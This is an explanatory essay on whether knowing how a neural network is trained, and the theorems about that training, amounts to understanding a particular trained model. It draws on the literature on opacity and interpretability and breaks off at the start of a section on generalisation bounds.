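# Can the Theory Behind a Learning Method Explain an Opaque Trained Model?

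## The question: understanding a method and understanding a model

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. A computer sets the weights by working through examples and repeatedly changing each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's errors, so nobody chooses them by hand. After enough adjustments, the network can label photographs or, if it is very large, hold a conversation.

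Engineers know every step of this procedure. They choose the structure of the network, the measure of error and the rule for changing the weights, and they can record every weight at every moment of training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, "Nothing about the learning process is hidden." Yet the makers of a finished network usually cannot say why it gave a particular answer. Just after Anthropic released its Claude 4 models, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported that no AI company disputes this about its own language models.

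One view is that if we know exactly how a network was trained, and have theorems about the training process, then we understand the network. The opposing view is that such knowledge explains the process but leaves the particular network as puzzling as before.

### One small classifier

Suppose a researcher wants a program that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. She collects 10,000 small grey photographs, each 32 pixels by 32, and labels every one. The computer represents each photograph as a list of 1,024 brightness values. She chooses a network with 100 units, called neurons, between the input and a single output neuron. Each of the 100 neurons multiplies every brightness value by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple threshold-like function. The output neuron does the same with the 100 results and returns a number between 0 (cat) and 1 (dog).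 The network has 102,500 weights, leaving out a few constants. Its structure determines the set of functions it can compute, one for each setting of the weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) calls this set the hypothesis class.

Training picks one function from that set. The researcher sets aside 2,000 photographs and starts the network with random weights. A loss function measures how wrong an output is; a common one squares the difference between the output and the correct label. The computer lowers the average loss over the remaining 8,000 photographs by gradient descent. For each weight, it works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a short way in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t)), where w(t) is the list of weights after t steps, ∇L is the slope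 of the loss with respect to each weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. After thousands of steps, the researcher stops and tests the network on the 2,000 photographs she set aside. If it labels 1,900 of them correctly, she will probably accept it. If it does badly, she changes some of her choices and trains again.

In this example, the learning method consists of the structure, the loss function, the source of photographs and the update rule. The trained model is the single function, with 102,500 fixed weights, that this run produced. Running the same method again from new random weights would produce a different trained model. The theoretical basis is whatever mathematics applies to the method before anyone looks at the trained weights.

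Anyone with those weights could do the arithmetic for a given photograph. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, grants that a person could trace every neuron's response this way and reach the classification. It would still be unclear why the network got the photograph right and how much each neuron contributed, and no step in the arithmetic is labelled as detecting ears or whiskers. Comparing two networks is also awkward because different arrangements of weights can compute the same function, as Søgaard (2024) notes in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*. Reordering the 100 middle neurons of the cat classifier, with each keeping its own weights, leaves the outputs unchanged, and there are about 10^158 possible orders. A trained model of this sort is opaque in the sense that people can read its inputs, weights and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from inputs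 to outputs. Interpretability is the study of how a particular trained model does this, by examining its internals or its behaviour.

*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), on the use of AI in mathematics, makes the same distinction. Students in a first course often write the training procedure themselves, so it isn't mysterious, but nobody can survey all the factors that govern the fully trained network's behaviour.

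### Three strengths of the view

The claim that theory lets us understand a trained model can mean at least three things.

The weak claim is that we can know from theory that a model will work. In the example, the researcher would have mathematical grounds to expect few errors on new photographs from the same source. The standard examples of such theory are generalisation bounds, theorems that cap the difference between a model's training error and its expected error on new data.

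The middle claim is that theory explains why models of a given kind work. The cat classifier has 102,500 weights and was trained on only 8,000 photographs, so it could probably have just memorised the labels. We therefore need to explain why it does well on new photographs, and the explanation might apply to every network trained in roughly this way.

The strong claim is that theory explains how this model reaches its outputs. If that is true, the researcher could use the theory to say what her classifier responds to in a photograph and why it labeled one particular terrier a cat.

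Neither understanding a method nor understanding a model guarantees the other. Someone might take apart a single small network, see exactly what it does, and still have no idea why networks of its kind generalise. Using a theory of the method to explain one model also requires an argument, because a fact about every network of a kind need not reveal how any one of them works.

Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student in computer science, gave an early statement of the view in a 2015 KDnuggets post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*. Among the senses in which a model might count as interpretable, Lipton included the possibility that a person might understand the learning algorithm that created the model without fully knowing how the model works. Such a person could perhaps say whether the model was the best in its class, or know in advance something about how well it would do on new examples.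 In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) called this algorithmic transparency and listed it alongside two properties of the model itself. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.

Lipton's example of algorithmic transparency was the linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. For some linear models, training provably reaches a unique solution, even on an unseen dataset. He wrote that deep learning lacks this property, and that although its training procedures work, researchers do not understand how and cannot guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem. So the paper that gave the view its best-known label supports little more than the weak claim for linear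 models.

The linear case also shows that excellent theory does little to support the strong claim, because a reader of the model's weights could still be badly misled. In the 2015 post, Lipton imagined a linear model that predicts diabetes. One would expect sugar intake to have a positive weight and exercise a negative one. But if the data also include blood glucose, a much better predictor, the weight shifts to glucose, and among many correlated inputs an apparently harmful factor can end up with a negative weight. With a million inputs, no short summary would be faithful.

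The case for theory has grown since then. Simon and colleagues point to simplified networks whose learning can be solved exactly, to simple laws that relate performance to scale, and to regularities that recur across very different systems. They admit that present understanding "remains primitive". They want a theory that mostly describes coarse aggregate statistics and accurately predicts the average case. It should not try to describe everything, since a map as detailed as the world would be useless. They compare their programme to physics and the study of individual networks' mechanisms to biology, and expect each to help the other. They defend the middle claim, but lean towards the strong claim in one respect, because they also want a theory to capture the important properties of a network's internal representations and final weights.

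### Who holds it

Nobody seems to have polled people on the view itself. In the closest survey, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 24.5% of Americans called generative AI systems transparent about how they produce their output. This is only loosely relevant, because a respondent may think the systems are bad at explaining their output and still assume that the engineers understand them.

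Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes that outsiders do assume this. Axios quotes him as writing that people outside the field are often surprised and alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own creations work. One executive's impression is weak evidence, and it suggests a general trust in engineers, since few of those outsiders can have had a theorem in mind. This fits Lipton's experience in 2015, when the demand for interpretability came mostly from outside the core machine learning community, and the people asking generally wanted to know what was happening in the model, not in the algorithm that trained it.

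The strong claim is hard to find among specialists. Facchini and Termine describe a received view in explainable AI, the field that tries to make opaque models understandable. They say most of its scholars implicitly treat opacity as a by-product of a model's inner complexity, a view that leads people to look for the remedy in the model. A philosophy project at the University of Bern treats the lack of a theory of deep learning and the lack of interpretability as separate gaps. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a set of interviews with researchers, Preetum Nakkiran doubted that deep learning would ever be interpretable in a strong sense, and suggested that interpretability findings turn into a theory as they become more general and precise. Theory would then come from studying trained models, which is the reverse of the order the strong claim needs. Stein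 and Raidl come closest to supporting the claim, since they expect that a better understanding of the learning process would "most likely" help with the opacity of the resulting model as well.

The view therefore looks more like an easy mistake than a popular doctrine. People who understand a learning method can wrongly assume that they also understand a model trained with it.

### Kinds of opacity

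The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes two ways such a model can be opaque. How-opacity concerns how a network changes its function in response to data, and what-opacity concerns what it learned. For the cat classifier, how-opacity covers the path of the weights during training, while what-opacity covers whether the finished network responds to the cat's ears or to the sofa behind it. Boge holds that what-opacity does not reduce to how-opacity. If he is right, we could have a complete account of training and still not know whether the network responds to the ears or the sofa.

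Søgaard makes a related distinction with stricter definitions. A network is training-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say how, in general, its parameters resulted from its training data, and inference-opaque when they cannot say why, in general, it predicts a given output from a given input. He illustrates the difference with two reasons a doctor might give for a cancer diagnosis. The doctor might say that a patch on the scan looks like a tumour, which resembles an explanation that addresses inference-opacity, or that the symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer, which resembles one that addresses training-opacity.

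To find where each kind of opacity comes from, Søgaard takes a model that everyone agrees is transparent, adds one property of neural networks, and considers whether the result is still transparent. One of his starting points is Naive Bayes, a classifier that combines simple frequencies, such as how often a word appears in favourable reviews. With a million such frequencies, its size alone makes it inference-opaque, because nobody can keep in mind all the small considerations that decide how it classifies a long review. It is still training-transparent, since each frequency is a count that a person could check. Anyone can follow how a neural network with just two weights computes an output. But if it learned from small batches of data in a random order that nobody recorded, that is enough to make it training-opaque, because the weights depend on the order and nobody can say how they came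 to have their values.

The enormous Naive Bayes model is a problem for the strong claim, because its training process is fully understood and people still cannot follow its decisions. This argument rests on intuitive judgements about how much a person can hold in mind, but those judgements are hard to dispute in the Naive Bayes case.

Søgaard also argues that inference-opacity does not depend on a network's history. A network's random starting weights could happen to be exactly the weights that another network reached through training. The two networks would then be identical, and so equally opaque, although one of them had learned nothing. That seems right as far as inspection goes, but a defender of theory can answer that there are other ways to understand something. A key cut by a locksmith and a scrap of metal that happens to have the same shape will open the same door, yet knowing about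 the locksmith still helps to explain why the key fits.

The method itself is not fully understood either. Stein and Raidl use "learning opacity" to mean a lack of understanding of how weights evolve during training, and they stress that it troubles even designers with full access to the process. They trace it to three features that training shares with complex systems in nature: small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each update feeds back into the next, and the course of training depends on the particular data. Removing these features would change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be permanent. Students who can program the procedure in a first course know the rule for a single step, but it is harder to understand what the rule does over a great many steps.

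Creel's division cuts across these. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing how the program actually ran, on particular hardware and data. A person can have any of them without the others. Cosmic rays, for instance, can flip bits in the computers aboard balloon-borne telescopes, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal the damage. Creel's most useful observation for trained models, made in a footnote, is that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. Functional transparency about the learning algorithm, even with formal guarantees of its performance, does not give us functional transparency about the learned one. Creel remarks that when a computer evolves a program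 by mutation and selection, we can know which class the final algorithm belongs to without knowing the algorithm. The researcher with the cat classifier is in much the same position. She knows the hypothesis class completely, because she chose it, but not the algorithm her model learned.

### What would count as understanding

The word "understanding" needs as much care as "opacity". Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of philosophical work on interpretability, distinguish two kinds. Explanatory understanding is understanding why something is so, and it requires explanatory information. Objectual understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject or domain fit together. It may not require any explanation, and in that respect it is weaker. A student who has finished a good course on neural networks has objectual understanding of deep learning. She knows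 how architecture, data and loss function relate to one another, but she may be unable to say why a particular classifier mislabeled an image.

Feeling that one understands a method or a model is poor evidence that one does. Beisbart and Räz cite work on hindsight and overconfidence, which strongly influence that feeling. They mention that some philosophers instead treat understanding as an ability, such as the ability to infer what would have happened had things been different. On that approach, explanatory understanding of a model means grasping why it behaves as it does well enough to say how it would have behaved under other conditions. This is separate from what scientists can learn about the world from a model. Emily Sullivan argues that ignorance of a model's workings need not be the main obstacle to such learning.

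If understanding is an ability, one can test for it. Someone whose theory explains how the cat classifier reaches its outputs should be able to predict its output on a new photograph. The prediction must come from the theory, because anyone can find out what a model does by running it.

She should also be able to distinguish the model from others produced by the same learning method. Suppose the researcher trains her network twice, from different random weights, and each version labels 1,900 of the 2,000 test photographs correctly. With 100 errors each, the two could disagree about as many as 200 photographs. She cannot work out which of them labelled a given photograph a dog from a result that holds for every model the method produces. The update rule, the starting weights and the exact sequence of data together determine the outcome, so she could reproduce either model by repeating its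 training run, but the copy would be no easier to understand than the original.

She should also be able to say what changes to the photograph, the weights or the training data would change the model's behaviour. Lipton shows why this matters with the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because these patients had received more aggressive treatment, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withheld the care that kept them alive. High accuracy on similar records would not have exposed the problem. Someone who knew how the hospital treated asthmatics, and that training reinforces any pattern that lowers the error, might well have suspected it without looking inside the model. Knowledge of a learning method, when it includes knowledge of the data,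 can sometimes help someone pass this test.

A person can also partly pass the test on prediction. Suppose a theorem guarantees that the classifier errs on at most 5% of new photographs from the same source. A person who knows only the theorem can look at a clear picture of a cat, predict the output "cat", and usually be right. But she can't pick out the photographs on which the model fails, she would make the same predictions for any other model with the same guarantee, and she doesn't know what would change the output from "cat" to "dog".

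## Philosophical arguments that knowing how a model was made is enough

Few writers explicitly defend the strong claim, but several have defended positions close to it. Writing out their arguments as premises and a conclusion is useful because the conclusion is sometimes about something other than the trained model.

### Short code and millions of weights

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs. After training, the same network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, build their case on this difference in size. Their argument is roughly this:

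1. To understand something in a meaningful way, people need a compact description of it.
2. The rules by which a network learns have a compact description. Nobody has found one for what the network has learned.
3. So, for the moment, we understand neural networks best through the rules by which they develop and learn.

Lillicrap and Kording explain compactness with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have long tried to write similar rules for Go in instruction books, mostly without success, because any short list leaves out much that would improve play. Even if we count only reasonably likely games of Go, with about 800 moves and 100 options at each, there are 10^1600 of them, and a piece of knowledge that ruled out half would still leave 5 × 10^1599.

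Recognising objects seems to be more like Go. Researchers have tried to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They could not easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people found the smaller networks no easier to understand. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the world contains many facts that can't be derived from any principle, so a system that knows them has to store them one by one. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song.

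But a short description of the training process does not fully describe the trained model. To reproduce the cat classifier, the researcher needs her training data and the random choices as well as the code. Her 8,000 training photographs contain 8,192,000 brightness values, about 80 times the number of weights in her network. A complete recipe for the trained model is therefore far longer than the weights it was supposed to replace. This is consistent with the view of Lillicrap and Kording, who divide a network into compact principles and incompressible data and say that the vast majority of the parameters come from the data.

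Cases in which the whole recipe is short are more revealing. As the blogger kripken (2026) notes, AlphaZero, a game-playing program that contains a neural network, learned chess by playing against itself, using only the rules and no human games. The rules of chess fit on a page or two. Together with the code and the number that seeds the random choices, they are enough to regenerate every weight, provided the hardware repeats its arithmetic exactly. These items form a short and complete description of the trained network, yet nobody can tell from it why the network prefers one move to another.

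A compact description may therefore be necessary for understanding, which is all the first premise claims, but it is not sufficient. The three rules of tic-tac-toe help because a person can use them to work out the next move, but a person can't work out AlphaZero's next move from the recipe for its network. segyges describes the same situation with language models in *do we understand how neural networks*. The author can write down the equation for gradient descent, and knows what problem the computer was given and that it found some solution, but has almost no idea what that solution is.

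Lillicrap and Kording accept this too. They write that we can point to a network's weights and elementary operations, but cannot otherwise say how it classifies an image as a cat or a dog. They think this would change if we had an intermediate language in which engineers could write a powerful network directly instead of training it. That is a demanding standard, since we understand plenty of things we could not build. Still, it shows how far they are from the strong claim, and anyone who cites them in support of it has misread them.

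There is a good case that knowing how a model was made gives us something its weights do not. Someone who had never heard of training could use a trained ImageNet network for the one task it already performs and little else. Someone who knows the architecture, the loss function and the learning rule can build variants, apply them to new problems and predict roughly what different data would produce. She can say, for instance, that a network trained on horses and zebras will probably learn to tell them apart. She therefore knows something about what would happen if the network were made differently, but this doesn't help her work out which change to one photograph would turn the output from "cat" to "dog".

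In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody familiar with the available techniques would claim to understand the well-known networks AlexNet, AlphaGo or GPT-2 well. The techniques have improved a great deal since then, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still describes interpreting networks with billions of parameters as an unsolved problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that better tools for observing a network's internals have widened the gap between seeing a feature and understanding the computation. Simon and colleagues note that interpretability researchers have mostly described which mechanisms trained networks contain, and that more work is needed on how and why those mechanisms form. If understanding the code already meant understanding the mechanisms, researchers would not still need to identify them or explain how they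 form.

Some neuroscientists hope for a compact description of the brain's activity, like the use of temperature and pressure in physics to summarise the motions of countless atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the comparison works, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They conclude that no compact model could perform the brain's tasks in a world that cannot itself be summarised. This conclusion need not count against the middle claim, because a theory of why networks generalise does not have to perform the task and could predict a network's average error without being able to recognise a balloon.

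### Sullivan's "general idea" of how a model works

Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, is interested in scientists who use opaque networks to learn about the world. One would think that they must understand a model before they can understand anything else by means of it. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), disagrees:

1. Scientists can use a model to understand a phenomenon without knowing how the model is implemented, provided they know something about it besides its inputs and outputs.
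2. Scientists who have trained and validated a network do know more than that. They have a general idea of how it works.
3. So the opacity of a network does not by itself prevent scientists from understanding a phenomenon with it. When they fail, the main reason is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Sullivan calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. Her conclusion is about understanding diseases or cities, and she grants that not knowing how a model is implemented can prevent us from understanding how the model itself works. The second premise is the one that matters for trained models, because it is the claim that knowing the process that made a model gives us knowledge, at least in outline, of the model itself.

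Sullivan supports the first premise with the example of factorials. The factorial of 7 is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 5,040. One program might compute it by multiplying 7 by the factorial of 6, which it finds by multiplying 6 by the factorial of 5, and so on down to 1. This program can't do any of the multiplications until it reaches 1. Another program might keep a running product: 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, 720, 5,040. The steps differ, and an engineer who wanted to check the calculation midway would choose the second program. But a climate scientist whose model uses factorials does not need to know which program it contains. Sullivan calls this kind of ignorance an implementation black box and thinks it is usually harmless, unlike not knowing what a factorial is.

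Her other example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest free square, and he repeated this until no coin had to move. The board ends up segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where only 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. It makes no difference whether someone runs the model with coins or in a programming language, and nobody needs to follow the path of a particular coin.

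Schelling's model shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone. For years after he published it, there was no evidence on whether segregation had arisen that way in any real city. Later surveys provided limited support. According to Sullivan, the model could then help to explain actual segregation because the link between the two had become less uncertain, although nobody had learned anything new about the model.

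Sullivan argues that neural networks are in a similar position. Their makers rely on statistical theory to choose training and test data, and may use techniques such as dropout, which randomly omits parts of the network during training so that it is less likely to learn quirks of the training data. Afterwards they can check the trained network with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. A map might show that a network that seemed to distinguish dogs from wolves was responding to snow in the background.

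Räz and Beisbart object to this argument's comparison with factorials. We know the factorial function, in the sense that a short rule gives the right output for every input, and may only be ignorant of which program computes it. With a neural network, we do not know the function either.

They illustrate this with a network that reads handwritten digits, each a grid of 28 by 28 black or white pixels. There are 2^784 possible images of this size, or about 10^236. We might have in mind the ideal function, which labels all of them correctly. We know its values for the 70,000 images in the standard training and test sets, but we have no rule that gives the rest. Or we might mean the function that the trained network computes. We can find its value for any image by running the network, but we have no description of it simpler than the network itself. Schelling's model does not help Sullivan here,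 because Schelling chose the rule that moves the coins and anyone can reason with it, whereas nobody chose the rules that a network learns.

This objection seems decisive against the factorial comparison. It leaves Sullivan's second premise standing, though, since a person could have a general idea of how a network works without knowing its function as we know factorials. Such an idea would be very general. By training and validating her network, the researcher with the cat classifier learns that it responds to patterns of brightness that went together with the labels in her 8,000 photographs, and that those patterns also worked well on the 2,000 she had set aside. She could say the same about any other network that her method produced. Sullivan acknowledges that such knowledge applies to nearly all networks, but replies that its generality does not make it irrelevant, just as the core of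 Schelling's model applies to many sorts of clustering and still helps to explain how segregation is possible. That is a fair reply if the question is how a network could predict a disease at all, but it doesn't address a question about one network in particular.

Saliency maps can distinguish one network from another, but using them means examining the trained model, so they cannot show that knowing how it was trained is enough. Räz and Beisbart also point out that a map only describes how the output would respond to small changes in a single image, and the response may be quite different for another image. They cite tests in which other researchers scrambled either the network or its training data. Some widely used methods produced much the same maps after the scrambling, so those maps reveal little about what the network learned.

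Sullivan argues for the importance of link uncertainty mainly by comparing three networks that she considers equally opaque. The Deep Patient model, trained on the records of more than 700,000 patients, predicted 78 medical problems and improved on the accuracy of earlier methods by 15%. One of its makers said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". The second network identifies skin cancer from pictures of moles. The third predicts whether people are gay or straight from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each of two people, one gay and one straight, it correctly identified which was which for 91% of pairs of men and 83% of pairs of women.

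Sullivan thinks we can learn the most from the skin cancer network because doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer. We can learn less from Deep Patient because researchers would still have to investigate the associations it finds. We can learn almost nothing from the face network about the origins of sexual orientation, which its makers hoped it would help explain, because it relied partly on grooming and the conventions of dating photographs. The three networks are equally opaque, so opacity can't explain why we learn more from some than from others.

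That conclusion is sound, but it does not show that opacity is harmless. Growing three plants in the same poor soil with different amounts of water can show that water matters, but not that the soil doesn't. Räz and Beisbart make this point in more abstract terms, and add that opacity and link uncertainty, which Sullivan wants to separate, are hard to keep apart. If a network predicts well because it relies on an accidental association in its data, Sullivan could call this a case of link uncertainty. But finding out which features the network uses, and how it combines them, means learning something about the network itself.

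Deep Patient is a good test of who is right, because it did surprisingly badly at predicting diabetes without complications. Its makers suspected that the frequency of screening was the cause. Doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a test order is weak evidence that a patient will get the disease. If they were right, the network had partly learned to follow doctors' decisions instead of patients' health. The researchers could think of this without reading the weights, but they needed to know how hospitals produce medical records, as someone would with the pneumonia model and its asthmatic patients. This supports Sullivan, because knowledge of the data led to a plausible idea about the trained model. But the idea remained a hypothesis, and they only thought of it after the network had failed.

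Räz and Beisbart conclude that whether Sullivan is right depends on what "understanding" means. Sullivan is right if scientists only want useful leads or a better grasp of how things in a field are related, because a network they do not understand can provide these. This is weak understanding, close to what the previous section called objectual understanding. But if scientists want to explain why something happens, a network that predicts it for unknown reasons is not enough, since the reasons may be bad. Räz and Beisbart think that theorems about a network's worst-case error could help to exclude bad reasons, but this depends on what such theorems establish about a single model.

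### Predicting a thunderstorm without explaining it

Beisbart later worked out the stronger notion in more detail in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025). He imagines a scientist who knows how to train a network, trains one successfully and uses it to predict some event, and he asks whether she thereby understands why the event occurs. The case is useful because she fully understands the training method but doesn't know what the network does with its data.

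Philosophers disagree about explanation, so Beisbart collects conditions that most of them could accept. To understand why something happened, a person must have an explanation of it, which Beisbart treats as an argument whose conclusion states what happened. The argument must include something that ordinary predictions can lack, such as a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism, and it should contain little irrelevant information. The explanation must also be at least roughly correct. The person must have good reason to accept it, must in fact accept it, and must be able to reason with it, for example by working out what would have happened if circumstances had been slightly different.

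His main example is the weather. In 2021, researchers trained a set of 32 networks on weather records covering the globe, with almost no scientific knowledge of the atmosphere built in. Their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European weather model. We can write a network's forecast as an argument:

1. At an earlier time, the temperature, pressure and other measurements had these values.
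2. Later values depend on earlier ones in the way given by the function f, which the network computes.
3. So the later measurements will have these values.

Someone who trusts the network has good reason to accept all of this. But the second line contains no law or cause that she can recognise. A conventional weather simulation, written out in the same way, has the Navier–Stokes equations in its second line. These laws of fluid motion also explain things quite unlike the weather, and the programmers know the equations are there because they put them there.

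Analysing f properly might reveal the same laws, and Beisbart does not deny this. But he says that the scientist cannot tell whether f contains them, and that she therefore cannot accept the explanation or reason with it. At most, she can believe that there is an explanation somewhere in the network. He compares this to trusting that Berta knows where the party is, which someone can be right to do without knowing where to go.

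In one case, researchers did find an explanation inside a network. In 2023, they trained a network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system. They then recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it using symbolic regression, which searches for a simple formula that fits a set of numbers. But Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the researchers had designed the network so that its connections represented forces between pairs of bodies, and had built in two of Newton's laws of motion.

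He means the phrase as a limitation, but it also suggests when knowing a method might reveal something about a model. The more a designer constrains what a network can learn, the more she knows about what it has learned. The gravity network's makers could say before inspecting it that certain values inside it would play the role of forces, but they had to examine the trained network to find the formula for those forces. Most networks have no such constraints. The cat classifier, for example, could have learned to respond to almost any arrangement of brightness.

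Beisbart concludes that scientists can still use a network as one tool in a longer investigation, and may end up with an explanation that they would not have found without it. His negative result applies to a scientist who stops at the prediction. Because that result is about explaining the weather, a defender of the strong claim could reply that storms are harder to explain than models. But the scientist's difficulty arises at the second line of the argument, where she knows only how she obtained f and that it works, so she would be no better able to explain the network.

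### Built by us, so understood by us

A more combative argument comes from three researchers who think that the talk of opacity is itself the mistake. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, object to what they call mysterianism about machines. In philosophy, mysterianism is the view that people can never understand the human mind. They consider it inappropriate at best, and malicious at worst, to say something similar about a system that engineers designed. Their argument is as follows:

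1. We know the mechanism of a neural network, because we designed and built it.
2. We also know what it is for, and which mathematical function we have asked it to approximate.
3. To know these things about an engineered system is to understand it, even if we cannot predict or control everything it does.
4. So we understand neural networks, and it is false that nobody knows how they work.

People do make the claim that these arguments are meant to refute. In 2023, Matt Welsh wrote in Communications of the ACM that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work", and others have said the same more dramatically. Guest and colleagues argue that "understanding" has no technical meaning in such statements, and that companies benefit from making their models seem mysterious. In a June 2026 reply, kripken agrees that the phrase can be a marketing line, and that it is a poor reason to think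 a machine might be conscious. But a company can profit from a true statement, so the motive does not settle whether this one is true.

The reply uses a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that we can study an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns what the system does and what task it serves. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure it uses and how it represents information. The implementation level concerns the physical machinery that carries out the procedure.

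A traditional chess program, written by people line by line, can be described at different levels. At the computational level, its task is to choose the best move in a given position. At the level of implementation, it is code that runs on a processor. Someone could know both of these facts without knowing how the program chooses a move. It might look up the position in a list of stored games, or calculate several moves ahead and score the results, perhaps counting three points for a knight and five for a rook.

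Someone who had bet money on beating the program would care a lot about the difference. If she knew that it calculates only three moves ahead, she could prepare a threat that takes four. If she knew that it relied on memory alone, she could make odd moves until the game reached a position it had not stored. Knowing that the program plays chess and runs on a particular processor would not help her with either plan. If she had the source code, she would search it for useful facts, such as how many moves ahead the program calculates.

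According to kripken, Guest and colleagues are right about the top and bottom levels of a neural network but omit the middle one. Engineers choose the arithmetic and supply examples of correct outputs, but they do not choose how the network produces those outputs. Nobody who trains a network on chess games specifies whether it should memorise positions or calculate, or how far ahead it should look.

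The second premise is weaker than it sounds, even at the top level. We know which function we trained the network to approximate, but the trained network computes a different function that only comes close to it. If we predicted the cat classifier's outputs from its purpose, we would be wrong about the photographs it mislabels.

Guest and colleagues could answer that this only shows that networks are hard to predict, which they have already granted. They write that every computational system, from pendulums to databases, behaves in ways we cannot predict or control. A double pendulum, with one rod swinging from the end of another, obeys simple equations, and physicists understand it well, but they cannot predict its motion far ahead because they cannot measure its starting position exactly. The comparison fails because we can already compute the cat classifier's output for any photograph.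 We lack an explanation of why it gives that output, whereas physicists can explain why the pendulum moves as it does.

The preprint makes a better argument in a passage that kripken quotes. Each artificial neuron works roughly like logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Statisticians understand logistic regression, so the preprint asks, "what is the difference when there are many hundreds or thousands?"

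In reply, kripken argues that neurons can do much more in combination than alone. A single neuron can compute only a narrow range of functions, and could not even pick out the legal moves in chess. Networks with a middle layer of neurons can approximate any reasonable function if they are large enough, and networks that run in a loop can in principle carry out any algorithm. Similarly, in physics, people understood how single particles collide long before they developed statistical mechanics and learned how large collections of particles behave.

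The reply can use the cat classifier instead of these theorems about what networks can do in principle, which are open to the objection that a real network is finite and may have learned something simple. If a single neuron reads a photograph directly, brightening a pixel with a positive weight always makes "dog" more likely, whatever the other pixels show. With 100 neurons between the photograph and the output, brightening the same pixel may favour "dog" in one photograph and "cat" in another, depending on the other pixels. We can know how each neuron works without knowing which of these interactions between pixels the training produced.

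Guest and colleagues do admit to one kind of ignorance. In another passage that kripken quotes, they write, "What we do not understand is the data compressed or stored" inside the model. They compare networks to databases, which hold information about the world without understanding it. On this view, when a language model surprises us, it is because we don't know the enormous body of text it was trained on.

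The difficulty is that the same data can be compressed in many ways. Ted Chiang, whom kripken quotes, imagines a file with a million worked examples of arithmetic. Various tricks could shrink the file, but the best method would probably be to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which would also solve problems that were never in the file. A chess network that only counted the value of the pieces would be compressing its games too, but very crudely, since it would treat any two positions with the same pieces as equal. Saying that a network stores compressed data therefore leaves open how it compresses them, which is a question about its algorithm. AlphaZero is again an awkward case because it produced its own games from rules that everybody knows, so whatever we fail to understand about its network isn't a hidden fact about the world that came from the data.

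We query an ordinary database in a language we know, and that language stays the same whatever data the database holds. A trained network, however, acquired its own way of turning a question into an answer along with the data.

Part of this dispute is about the word "understand". Guest and colleagues can use it for knowledge of the top and bottom levels, and kripken does not call that usage wrong. Guest and colleagues discuss Marr in connection with the puzzle of how a physical mechanism could have thoughts and feelings, a gap they hold nobody can bridge even in principle. Kripken agrees that looking for feelings among the weights would be pointless. But how far ahead a chess program calculates is an ordinary fact that someone can discover without settling anything about feelings. Anyone who doesn't know it will miss ways to beat the program.

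Researchers have examined neural networks trained on chess and found that they represent the state of the board internally, and that some compute things that correspond to human ideas, such as the value of a piece or whether the queen is in danger. Ordinary language models raise similar questions. A model can correctly summarise a passage from a fantasy novel about a man with an invented name, although the name presumably never appeared in its training data. It may parse the sentence and treat the name as a kind of variable, or it may do something less systematic. Its makers know its architecture and training objective, but these are compatible with both possibilities.

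In some systems, the top and bottom levels determine the middle one. Logistic regression's structure, for example, allows only one procedure, which is to weigh the inputs and add them up. The builder of a single neuron can therefore claim to understand how it works, but this reasoning does not apply to a network that could label the same photographs in many different ways. To extend the claim to such a network, Guest and colleagues would need a theory of which procedure training selects from all those that fit the data. According to kripken, it is still unknown whether training searches the whole range of algorithms that a large enough network could carry out.

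## What a generalisation theorem says about a single model

Räz and Beisbart hope that theorems about a network's worst-case error could help rule out bad reasons for its success. Whether the theorems can do this depends on what they assume and what "worst case" covers. The simplest generalisation bound has a short proof, and many newer bounds for neural networks refine it.

### Training error and true risk

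*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces the theory with the example of someone who buys mangoes at a market in Groningen and wants to predict from a mango's colour and softness whether it will taste good. The shopper has already eaten some mangoes and remembers which were good.

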